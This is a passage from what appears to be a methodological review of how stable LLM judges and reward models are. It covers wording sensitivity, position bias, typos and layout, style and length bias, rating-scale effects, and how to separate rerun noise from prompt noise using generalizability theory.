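Choi and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that larger models are consistently steadier on text, which seems to contradict the Qwen3 result above. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 was steadier than the 30-billion one on all four criteria for summaries, but on only three of the ten for dialogue and chatbot responses. That makes seven of 14, the number we would expect if size made no difference.

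### Rewording the response that the judge reads

The wording of the response can also affect a judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND that tests for this. The tool paraphrases a response, keeps the judge's instruction the same, and checks whether the verdict matches the expected label. The table gives the average result for four judges, alongside the result when given the original responses several times.

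| Benchmark | Paraphrased responses | Unchanged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade (student essays, rated 1–6) | 60.0% | 37.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful content) | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| FORTRESS (security misuse) | 57.5% | 83.3% |

On two of the three benchmarks, the judges did better on the paraphrases than on the originals. Paraphrasing probably didn't make them more reliable. The measure mixes instability with error, since a judge that gives the same wrong verdict every time is stable but scores zero. There are also only about ten responses per benchmark, so a single judge's result could easily be off by 15 points. The 26-point drop on FORTRESS suggests a real sensitivity to wording, but it needs a larger test. Using the tool for a paraphrase baseline would require comparing the verdict on each paraphrase with the verdict on the original instead of with the label.

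### Steady averages and unsteady verdicts

Verdicts on individual items can change a lot while the average hardly moves. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. Running the same instruction again moved the overall score by about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

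Changing the instruction can have the same effect. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, which changes the criteria as well as the wording, 26.9% of outcomes changed, 6.7 percentage points more than expected from reruns, but the score moved by only half a point. Changes in outcomes don't always cancel out in the score. Asking for a verdict without reasoning, and also dropping some other instructions, lowered the score by about four points and changed 41.6% of outcomes, mostly into ties.

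Subasic and colleagues found something similar when they compared judges with people. On three datasets with human ratings, the best of the five wordings raised the judges' correlation with those ratings by at most 0.02 over the original wording. Judged by this correlation alone, wording seems to hardly matter.

Subasic and colleagues also had a judge rank four models under each of the five wordings and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For the correctness of answers in SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, the average tau was 0.18. If there were no ties, two wordings disagreed on the order of about 41% of model pairs on average, close to the 50% expected of random rankings. GPT-4o's rank varied from first to third depending on the wording.

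The ranking never changed for general response quality on a set of everyday dialogues, even though this kind of judge had one of the lowest kappas in the table. The four models may have been further apart on this task, and noise rarely reverses a wide gap. The test used only 100 examples per task, and Subasic and colleagues don't report how often plain reruns would have reordered the models, so the rewording may not have caused all of the reversals.

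### Is prompt sensitivity mostly a scoring error?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the main dissent, argues that much of language models' reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring and shrinks when an LLM judge does the scoring.

In one study, seven models answered questions from six benchmarks, with each question worded 12 ways. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual automatic method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, without using a written answer. By that method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge read the model's answers and compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of four models also became more stable, with the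 average rank correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

This is convincing evidence against rigid scoring. Hua and colleagues also had people check the judge's decisions, and they agreed closely with the judge (kappa = 0.92). On a mathematics benchmark, a scoring program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. Stable rankings apparently depend on the scorer being able to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, whether or not it is a language model.

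But the experiment reworded only the questions to the models under test. The judge's instruction stayed the same for all 12 wordings, so the results can't show how much the judge's scoring would change if that instruction were reworded. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that if a judge takes over the scoring because it is more stable, someone has to measure how stable it is.

Hua and colleagues could argue that their judge had an easy task, since it saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched. When they replaced the judge with a different model on ARC-Challenge, every model's accuracy changed by less than a point. This makes a large effect of wording less likely but doesn't rule it out. The correctness judge of Subasic and colleagues also compares answers with a correct one, yet it produced an average kappa of 0.47 and the unstable SQuAD rankings. However,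 it rated answers from 1 to 5, and a yes/no match may well be less sensitive to wording.

In the data from Hua and colleagues, the models' average accuracy was stable across the 12 wordings, but many individual answers changed. According to their human annotators, the model's answers were either all correct or all incorrect on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, at least one wording changed whether the answer was correct. That share was 48% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

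The choice of scorer therefore affects the size of the baseline when someone rewords test prompts to check a claimed improvement. Many of the 12 wordings also changed the requested form of the answer, for example from "Answer: B" to "I have chosen option B". A scorer that recognises only one of these forms would count the other as an error and make the wording noise look much larger than it is.

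## Order swaps, layout, style and rating scales

Even without any rewording, an LLM judge's verdict can change with the order of two answers, blank lines, typos, or the range of the rating scale. Some of these effects push every comparison the same way, and a well-designed test can cancel them. The others belong in the noise floor, the smallest difference that a test can tell apart from noise. Length and formatting are harder to classify because readers may care about them.

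### Which answer comes first

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. The swap test detects it by giving the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge chooses the same position both times, it has reversed its verdict.

The flip rate alone doesn't reveal whether the judge prefers one position or is merely inconsistent. In this invented example, two judges compare models A and B on 100 questions, without ties:

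| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A's answer in both orders | 40 | 40 |
| Chose B's answer in both orders | 36 | 36 |
| Chose the first-shown answer both times | 22 | 12 |
| Chose the second-shown answer both times | 2 | 12 |
| A's win rate when shown first | 62% | 52% |
| A's win rate when shown second | 42% | 52% |
| Average of both orders | 52% | 52% |

Both judges have a flip rate of 24%. Judge 1 strongly prefers the first position, so someone who always showed A first would report a 62% win rate. Averaging the two orders removes this advantage. Judge 2 has no overall preference for either position, so averaging has no such advantage to remove.

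The remaining inconsistency makes the average less certain. If a judge guesses at random on a question, its two verdicts agree half the time, so Judge 2's 24 reversals suggest that it guessed on about 48 questions. Those guesses give the averaged win rate a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. For Judge 1, if the excess of first-position choices is a steady preference, the same calculation gives about 8 guesses and a standard deviation of 1 point. Judge 1 looks worse in a single order but is more precise than Judge 2 when both orders are averaged.

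Bellibatlu and colleagues recount that in 2023 Peiyi Wang and others found position bias in LLM judges strong enough to need explicit correction. Shi and others later tested 12 judges on more than 100,000 comparisons and described the bias as a stable property of each model, strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

### Current judges still have it

Recent measurements of how often judges give inconsistent verdicts when the order of answers is swapped vary widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of swapped pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the older Llama3-8B. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders on 78.7% of pairs from one dataset. Random guessing would do so on 50% of pairs, so random inconsistency alone can't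 explain that figure.

The preferred position can also depend on the task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that GPT-4o-mini chose the first-shown answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. This is evidence of position bias only if the better answer was equally likely to come first. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where the same model compared summaries, 273 of its 329 order-affected comparisons favoured the second position, 27 favoured the first, and 29 followed neither pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-affected comparisons, of which 794 favoured the second position and one favoured the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142, with a much weaker preference for the second position.

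In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) ran swap tests on two collections of 200 texts that people had already rated: school reading passages and student essays. "Close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest gaps in human rating, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's ranking of the texts and the human ranking.

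| Judge and texts | Same choice in both orders | Close pairs | Far pairs | Reversals favouring first position | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, passages | 80% | 66% | 96% | 97% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, essays | 73% | 62% | 84% | 3% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, passages | 78% | 72% | 90% | 61% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, essays | 79% | 74% | 85% | 21% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-4B, passages | 22% | 9% | 46% | 100% | 0.68 |
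| Gemma-3-4B, essays | 34% | 19% | 53% | 100% | 0.67 |

When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent, it almost always favoured the first position on passages and the second on essays. In a test with equal numbers of passages and essays, about 43% of its reversals would favour the first position. That would look like nearly balanced noise, although it came from two strong preferences, so the split is worth checking separately for each type of task.

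### Why close pairs flip more, and what averaging costs

The Bradley-Terry formula, with one extra term, explains why position bias shows up mainly on close pairs. Let d be A's true lead over B in log-odds, and b the bonus that the judge gives to the first position. Then

$$P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A first}) = \sigma(d+b), \qquad P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A second}) = \sigma(d-b)$$

The bonus b is the same for every pair, but it only decides the outcome when the answers are close. If b is 2, swapping the order changes the more likely winner whenever the true lead is smaller than 2.

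The formula also shows that averaging verdicts over the two orders stops position bias from favouring either model but shrinks real differences. When A and B are equally good, the average is the correct 50%. But if A has a true lead of 1, it should win 73% of the time. With b = 2, it wins 95% when shown first and 27% when shown second, an average of only 61%. If the judge's probabilities are available, averaging the log-odds instead gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the correct lead.

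Brocai and Becker argue that reversals on close pairs matter little, because verdicts on two nearly equal texts should be near-random and ranking those two in the wrong order barely affects a ranking of 200. Gemma-3-4B made the same choice in both orders on only 22% of passage pairs, yet it ranked the passages about as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which did so on 78%. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on far pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. Consistency on all pairs had a correlation of 0.56, which was not statistically significant with so few combinations.

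This argument works well for ranking a wide range of texts when the judge sees each pair in both orders. It is less reassuring for someone comparing two versions of a chatbot, because most of those pairs may be close. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and as people use them to compare similar leading models.

Order can matter even when the judge rates answers against a rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed rubric order with a balanced one, and the top-rated answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even the judge with the least average bias changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes probably came from answers with nearly equal ratings, which a rerun might also have reordered. According to the paper, random shuffling is enough if the only aim is to improve correlation with the reference ratings.

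### Blank lines and typos

A judge should ignore blank lines, extra spaces and indentation in ordinary prose. Dev and colleagues tested these three layout changes with the same tool and four judges as in their paraphrase test. The table shows how often the verdict matched the expected label.

| Benchmark | Unchanged responses | Three layout changes |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade (essays) | 37.5% | 35.0–52.5% |
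| HarmBench (harmful content) | 68.2% | 50.0–61.7% |
| FORTRESS (security misuse) | 83.3% | 72.5–82.5% |

They conclude that layout disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does, and suggest that typos might too, though they tested none. The evidence on layout is weak. On Persuade, two of the three layout changes gave better results than sending the unchanged essays again, and on FORTRESS all three gave better results than paraphrasing. On HarmBench, results dropped under every layout change. That drop may be real, but each test used only about ten responses.

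In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested typos on 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype. In one example, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question asks who lacked stamina. The judge decides whether the response points to one employee, the other, or neither. The researchers then gave each word a 30% chance of a typo, which they consider close to real user text, and asked the judge again.

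| Judge | Verdicts changed | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |

Llama's changes are a shared wording shift rather than random noise, because typos raised the share of responses it considered biased from about 45% to 51%. Only 55% of its original verdicts were neutral, so having more neutral verdicts to change doesn't explain the rise. If one group of users makes more typos than another, Llama could report a difference in bias that is due only to spelling.

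GPT-5.4's changes were nearly balanced, and its flip rate stayed around 2% under every kind of noise tested at this level, including informal spelling and missing punctuation. That pattern could be mostly rerun noise. The three open models always picked their most probable output, so rerun noise is unlikely to explain their results.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a neutral verdict requires understanding the whole response, while a surviving fragment can be enough to point to one person. This is plausible but untested. The typos also corrupted people's names, so the judge may have been matching damaged names to the options. No human checked that the altered responses kept their meaning. A verdict that points to one person also doesn't necessarily follow a stereotype. The 3,822 items come from only 42 questions, but when the researchers combined typos with informal spelling and missing punctuation,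 Llama's shift towards naming someone appeared on 41 of them, so a few odd questions can't explain it.

### When style outweighs correctness

Style can change a reward model's score much more than the content error the model is supposed to detect. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and quantum superposition at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

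RM-Bench tests this on 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. In "Easy" pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, in "Normal" pairs the styles match, and in "Hard" pairs the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

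The benchmark is best known for a figure of 46.6%, given in the paper's abstract as the average for leading models under style interference. In the detailed results, 46.6% is the Hard accuracy of one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall score at the time. Hard accuracy among the top 20 models ranged from 33.1% to 69.4%, and most of these models scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing.

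Newer models do much better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a new series of reward models on 26 million curated preference pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, kept their training data but reweighted the preference pairs to reduce style bias. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
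| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Same model, plus 14 million pairs with reversed labels | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

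Hard accuracy alone can be misleading. SOLAR had the highest Hard accuracy of the 2024 top 20, but it did worse on Easy pairs, so it seems to score plainer answers higher. The reweighted Gemma model gained 14.2 points on Hard pairs and lost 14.0 on Easy ones, while its Normal accuracy fell slightly. It relies less on style but is no better at detecting errors. The best Skywork models also improved on Normal pairs, so they probably are better at detecting errors.

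Some recent systems that use a language model as the grader also have high overall scores on RM-Bench. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% for its method with Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 73.1% for a GPT-4o judge. These averages don't show how much of the remaining error comes from style.

### Is a longer answer a better answer?

RM-Bench can treat style as a distraction because one response in each pair is wrong. A good reward model should prefer a short correct answer to a long incorrect one. It doesn't follow that it should score short and long versions of the same correct answer equally.

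The short versions in RM-Bench are summaries that leave a lot out. In the general-knowledge category, correct answers average 40 tokens in the short version and 351 in the detailed one. Removing Markdown was supposed to keep the content, but the correct safety responses shrank from 385 tokens to 172. Headings and asterisks are unlikely to make up more than half of a response, so some content was probably lost too.

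People often choose longer answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite rates of 56% to 63% across open preference datasets, and Bellibatlu and colleagues found about 70% in the human votes they used. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so this doesn't prove that people value length itself, but it is a reason not to count every effect of length as an error. A list can also make instructions easier to follow, and a table can make a comparison clearer.

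How to treat style, like wording, depends on the claim being tested. A test of whether users prefer model A should keep its formatting, while a test of whether A's answers are more accurate should put both models' answers in the same style. Matching the styles is safer than averaging over them because, as with position bias, a strong style preference shrinks real differences even when it favours each side equally often. The 2024 Skywork model's accuracy is 74.7% when the styles match, while its Easy and Hard accuracies average 67.8%.

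Some formatting choices, such as whether a mathematics answer is in a box or under a heading, have no plausible value to a reader. In reWordBench, that choice changed one Skywork model's accuracy by more than 20 points. Both responses should use the same format in such cases.

### The range of the rating scale

Researchers often convert ratings from different scales to a common range of 0 to 100:

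$$S_{\text{norm}} = 100 \times \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

This makes the endpoints match but doesn't ensure that the judge uses the scales in the same way. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate the same answers on 13 numerical ranges, changing nothing else in the instructions. On Arena-Hard, the average was 97.4 with a scale of 0 to 5 but 93.3 with either 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. A four-point difference between two published averages could therefore come entirely from the choice between two common scales.

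Unusual ranges caused larger shifts. With a range of 0.74 to 1.48, the Arena-Hard average fell to 89.9. Across six benchmarks and all the alternative ranges, 14.2% of individual ratings differed by more than 10 points from the rating on the 0-to-5 scale. Benchmarks that require more judgement, such as those for writing, were generally more sensitive than those with checkable answers.

The main cause seems to be the judge's tendency to pick familiar numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to only 80 points. On a scale from 0 to 5, its most common rating was the maximum, which converts to 100. The scale from 1.3 to 2.04 is just as odd but caused little trouble, because a 2.0 converts to about 95.

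Telling the judge to give a perfect answer the maximum rating helped more on some tasks than on others. On the 6.2-to-7.2 scale, it reduced the share of ratings off by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of mathematics problems, where it is easier to tell when an answer is perfect, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard.

The choice of judge matters even more. On questions with known answers, switching from the 0-to-5 scale to a 0.74-to-1.48 scale moved 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's ratings by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

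Kim and colleagues also rated answers from eight models on six of the scales. Changing the scale never changed the order of the models on either of two benchmarks, even though the average score on Arena-Hard fell by 9.8 points with the 0.74–1.48 scale. Some of the weaker models lost more points than the stronger ones, which changed the gaps between models. A five-point gap on one scale therefore can't be used as the noise floor for another. Fewer rating levels can also hide instability, as when Bellibatlu and colleagues merged five ratings into two.

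### Cancel it, count it or keep it

| Source of change | Rule | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for one position | Cancel by design | Judge every pair in both orders and average; check the direction for each task |
| Inconsistency left after the swap | Include in the noise floor | Repeat each order to see how much is rerun noise |
| Spacing and indentation | Cancel by design | Give all responses the same layout before judging |
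| Typos and informal spelling | Include in the noise floor if equally common on both sides; otherwise cancel | Correct the spelling on both sides, or add the same kinds of errors to both |
| Length and Markdown | Treat as a real preference, unless the claim is only about content | Leave the style alone, or match it for a claim about content |
| Format of the final answer | Cancel by design | Use one format for all responses |
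| Range of the rating scale | Cancel by design | Use one common range throughout and define its maximum |

The judge's purpose can override these rules. Typos are a real fault in a job application, and indentation can determine whether a Python program runs. An edit belongs in the noise floor only if the people who rely on the score would agree that it should make no difference.

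## Separating wording noise from other sources of variation

A larger test set reduces some kinds of noise but not others. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, can separate them. Researchers use it to estimate how much of the variation in exam marks comes from the pupils, the questions and the markers, and the same arithmetic works for chatbots, test items and judge instructions.

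### The parts of a score

Suppose a judge rates the answers of several chatbots ("systems") to the same N items, under the same W wordings of its instruction, with R reruns of each rating. The model treats every rating as a sum:

$$X_{siwr} = \mu + \nu_s + \nu_i + \nu_w + \nu_{iw} + \nu_{si} + \nu_{sw} + \nu_{siw} + \varepsilon_{siwr}$$

Here μ is the overall average, and ν_s is how far system s lies above or below it, which is what the researcher wants to know. The terms ν_i, ν_w and ν_iw describe how generous the judge is on an item, under a wording, and with a particular combination of the two. They are the same for every system. The remaining terms can make one system look better than another:

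- **System × item (ν_si).** System A is better at chemistry questions and system B at poems, so the result depends on which questions are in the test.
- **System × wording (ν_sw).** An instruction that mentions clarity favours the system with shorter answers, and does so on every item.
- **System × item × wording (ν_siw).** A wording happens to favour A on one item and B on another.
- **Rerun noise (ε).** The judge gives a different rating to exactly the same input.

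When we subtract B's average from A's, every term without an s cancels, including how harsh each wording makes the judge overall. This works only if we score both systems with the same wordings. If we subtract scores from two papers that used different instructions, the result still includes the difference in harshness.

The terms that survive average out at different rates. Each system's mean contains N separate system × item effects, so their variance is divided by N. It contains only W system × wording effects, because each applies to all the items at once. There are NW of the three-way effects and NWR reruns. The two systems' effects are independent in this model, so their variances add, which gives the factor of 2:

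$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X_A - \bar X_B) = 2\left[\frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sw}}{W} + \frac{\sigma^2_{siw}}{NW} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{NWR}\right]$$

The second term is the variance due to shared wording shifts. It does not depend on N, so adding more items would not reduce it.

The formula assumes that the items and wordings are random samples from those the researcher would accept, and that every item appears under every wording. The second assumption doesn't hold when responses are reworded, because each response has its own paraphrases. Most of the wording noise is then independent from one response to the next, so it shrinks with more items. Adding items doesn't remove the effect of any rewriter habit that affects one side of the comparison more than the other.

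### Why more items may not help

The next table uses invented variances for ratings on a 0-to-5 scale: 0.50 for system × item, 0.01 for system × wording, 0.20 for the three-way term and 0.10 for reruns. The system × wording variance is by far the smallest of the four.

| Items | Wordings | Reruns | Ratings per system | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.15 |
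| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 5 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.12 |

Using ten times as many items or five reruns barely reduces the noise, but using five wordings nearly halves it. Even when the total is fixed at 500 ratings, using five wordings on a fifth of the items gives less noise than using one wording on all of them.

A researcher who uses one wording can't see this problem in the data. With 500 items, the usual standard error, computed from the spread across items, would be 0.057, but the real uncertainty is 0.15. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true gap only about 53% of the time. With 5,000 items, the interval is narrower and contains the true gap only 19% of the time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern in data from Chatbot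 Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. Intervals that ignored the choice of judge and prompt became less reliable as the sample grew.

Kishore applies the same arithmetic to the reliability of ratings of individual texts, again with simulated data. One prompt and one judge model give a reliability coefficient of 0.74. Five reruns raise it to 0.78, while four ratings from two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. The exact figures depend on the simulation, but reruns will always improve reliability less than adding prompts and models when wordings and models disagree more than reruns do.

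Estimating the wording variance takes more wordings than one might expect. If wording effects are normally distributed and other noise is negligible, a 95% interval for their variance runs from 0.27 to 40 times the estimate with three wordings, from 0.36 to 8.3 times with five, and from 0.47 to 3.3 times with ten. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also warns that three phrasings are too few, and Kishore recommends six to ten. Five wordings may be enough to average over, but they give only a rough estimate of how much wording effects vary.

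### Adding judges

A claim that should hold for any capable judge needs several of them. With J judges, the variance of the gap becomes

$$2\left[\frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{sw}}{W}+\frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2_{swj}}{WJ}+\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{siw}}{W}+\frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2_{siwj}}{WJ}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{WJR}\right)\right]$$

The system × judge term, σ²_sj/J, covers cases where one judge rates a system's style more highly than another judge does. The system × wording × judge term covers wordings that raise a system's score with only one judge. Adding more items does not reduce either term.

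The same change in wording can affect judges differently. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and their interaction for another 5.6%. One judge, Gemma 27B, was much harsher than the others under a plain prompt but typical under the other prompts. Prompting strategies differ more than paraphrases do, and a shift that affects all systems equally would cancel in a comparison. Still, a wording effect measured on one judge may not apply to another.

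### Rerun noise at temperature zero

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tests the common assumption that a judge's verdicts are reproducible when its temperature is zero and its model version is fixed. Four judges each compared the answers of ten chatbots with those of a fixed reference model, and repeated every comparison to give ten runs. The flip rates below are the chance that two runs disagree on a comparison. The last two columns show how many of the nine pairs of neighbours on the Arena-Hard leaderboard were too close to separate, first as measured and then after averaging out the judge's rerun noise.

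| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Inseparable neighbours | Without rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | – | 7 | 7 |

Two neighbours in the ranking count as inseparable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of simulated repeats of the benchmark. Each repeat used a fresh sample of prompts and one run per prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, four of Gemini's nine neighbouring pairs were inseparable.

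The limited number of prompts causes most of this. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, yet it left more neighbours inseparable than Gemini did. In the formula, the system × item variance was too large for 500 prompts, and a perfectly repeatable judge would not have reduced it. The number of inseparable neighbours also depends on how similar the ten chatbots are.

Rerun noise matters more for single verdicts. Gemini changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of comparisons. On those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which gives the overall rate of 4.9%. Gemini's top three chatbots were the same in every run, while Sonnet 4.5's top three differed between runs more than half the time. Yorke placed one chatbot on a 28-model leaderboard three times with the same judge, and it came 11th, 7th and 11th.

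Yorke's flip rates also show that the instruction can affect rerun noise. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before its verdict, 18% to 21% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 2% to 7% when it gave only the verdict. A rerun baseline for one instruction may therefore be quite wrong for another.

When rerun noise is very low, researchers should check for caching, where the provider returns a stored answer instead of running the model again. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of the repeated ratings were initially stored copies, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent. Ayyagari did not disable caching, so some of Haiku's consistency could come from it. A few of Haiku's verdicts did change, so the reruns can't all have been stored copies.

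Reward models can have rerun noise too, even though they don't sample their output. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes an older case in which a user scored the same preference pairs with the same reward model and changed only the batch size, the number of texts processed together. Ranking accuracy was 42.9% with a batch size of one, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three.

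The RewardBench developers found several reasons why the same text can get different scores when processed in batches, including badly truncated inputs and small numerical differences inside the models. The worst errors came from a type of model for which the software didn't properly support batches but gave no warning. Five copies of one text got scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74. After some fixes, a stronger reward model's accuracy still varied from 76.4% to 77.6% depending on batch size, and the developers consider an error of 1 to 3% unavoidable. The user's model was especially vulnerable because its chosen and rejected responses had nearly the same average score, so many pairs were probably close to a tie. Scoring copies of one text in different batches is a quick check to run before building a paraphrase baseline.

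### Subtracting the reruns

A short calculation shows what remains when Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract agreement on reruns from agreement across wordings. Suppose that on some item the judge gives verdict k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other. Two independent verdicts then agree with these probabilities:

$$\text{first wording twice: } \sum_k p_k^2 \qquad \text{second wording twice: } \sum_k q_k^2 \qquad \text{one of each: } \sum_k p_k q_k$$

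Subtracting the average of the two rerun figures from the figure across wordings gives

$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac12\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\tfrac12\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

If a judge says "yes" with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other, verdicts across wordings agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Reruns agree with probability 0.82 under the first wording and 0.52 under the second, an average of 0.67. The difference, 0.58 − 0.67 = −0.09, matches the right-hand side, −½(0.3² + 0.3²).

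The right-hand side is zero when the two wordings produce identical probabilities and negative otherwise. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that testing against exactly zero is not very informative, because two different prompts will almost never produce identical probabilities. The size of the loss matters more. Because the shift in probability is squared, small shifts have little effect. A drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.75 is half as large as the drop in the example but reduces agreement by only a quarter as much.

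Both wordings need reruns. With reruns of the first wording alone, the example would give 0.58 − 0.82 = −0.24, and with reruns of the second alone it would give +0.06, as if rewording had made the judge more consistent. In Yorke's results, switching GPT-4.1 to verdicts without reasoning changed 28.2 percentage points more outcomes than reruns did if the baseline is the average of both set-ups, but 20.5 or 36.0 points more if it comes from only one.

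### A noisy judge can look insensitive to wording

The subtraction removes rerun noise from the total, but it doesn't make judges with different amounts of rerun noise comparable. Suppose a judge's log-odds of "yes" are +1 under one wording and −1 under another. At a temperature of 1, it says "yes" 73% of the time under the first wording and 27% under the second. Two verdicts agree 60.7% of the time when the wording is the same and 39.3% when it differs, a loss of 21.4 points. If the temperature is lowered to near zero and nothing else changes, the judge always says "yes" under the first wording and "no" under the second, and the loss is 100 points.

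The verdict probabilities do differ by 21 points at that temperature, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that wording hardly affects the judge.

Bellibatlu and colleagues saw a loss shrink in this way when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that normally lets a model carry out longer tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and did not let them set the temperature.

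| Task | Connection | Agreement on reruns | Agreement across wordings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Direct | 99.8% | 79.2% | 20.6 points |
| Coherence | Harness | 68.4% | 56.0% | 12.4 points |
| Factuality | Direct | 100.0% | 95.6% | 4.4 points |
| Factuality | Harness | 91.0% | 90.0% | 1.0 point |

The loss alone suggests that Haiku is less sensitive to wording in the harness than through a direct connection. But rewording changed its coherence ratings on 44% of items in the harness, compared with 21% through a direct connection. The researchers' 90% cut-off for agreement on reruns would exclude the coherence result but keep the factuality result, whose loss shrank by more than three quarters. It seems safer to report both agreement figures next to the loss.

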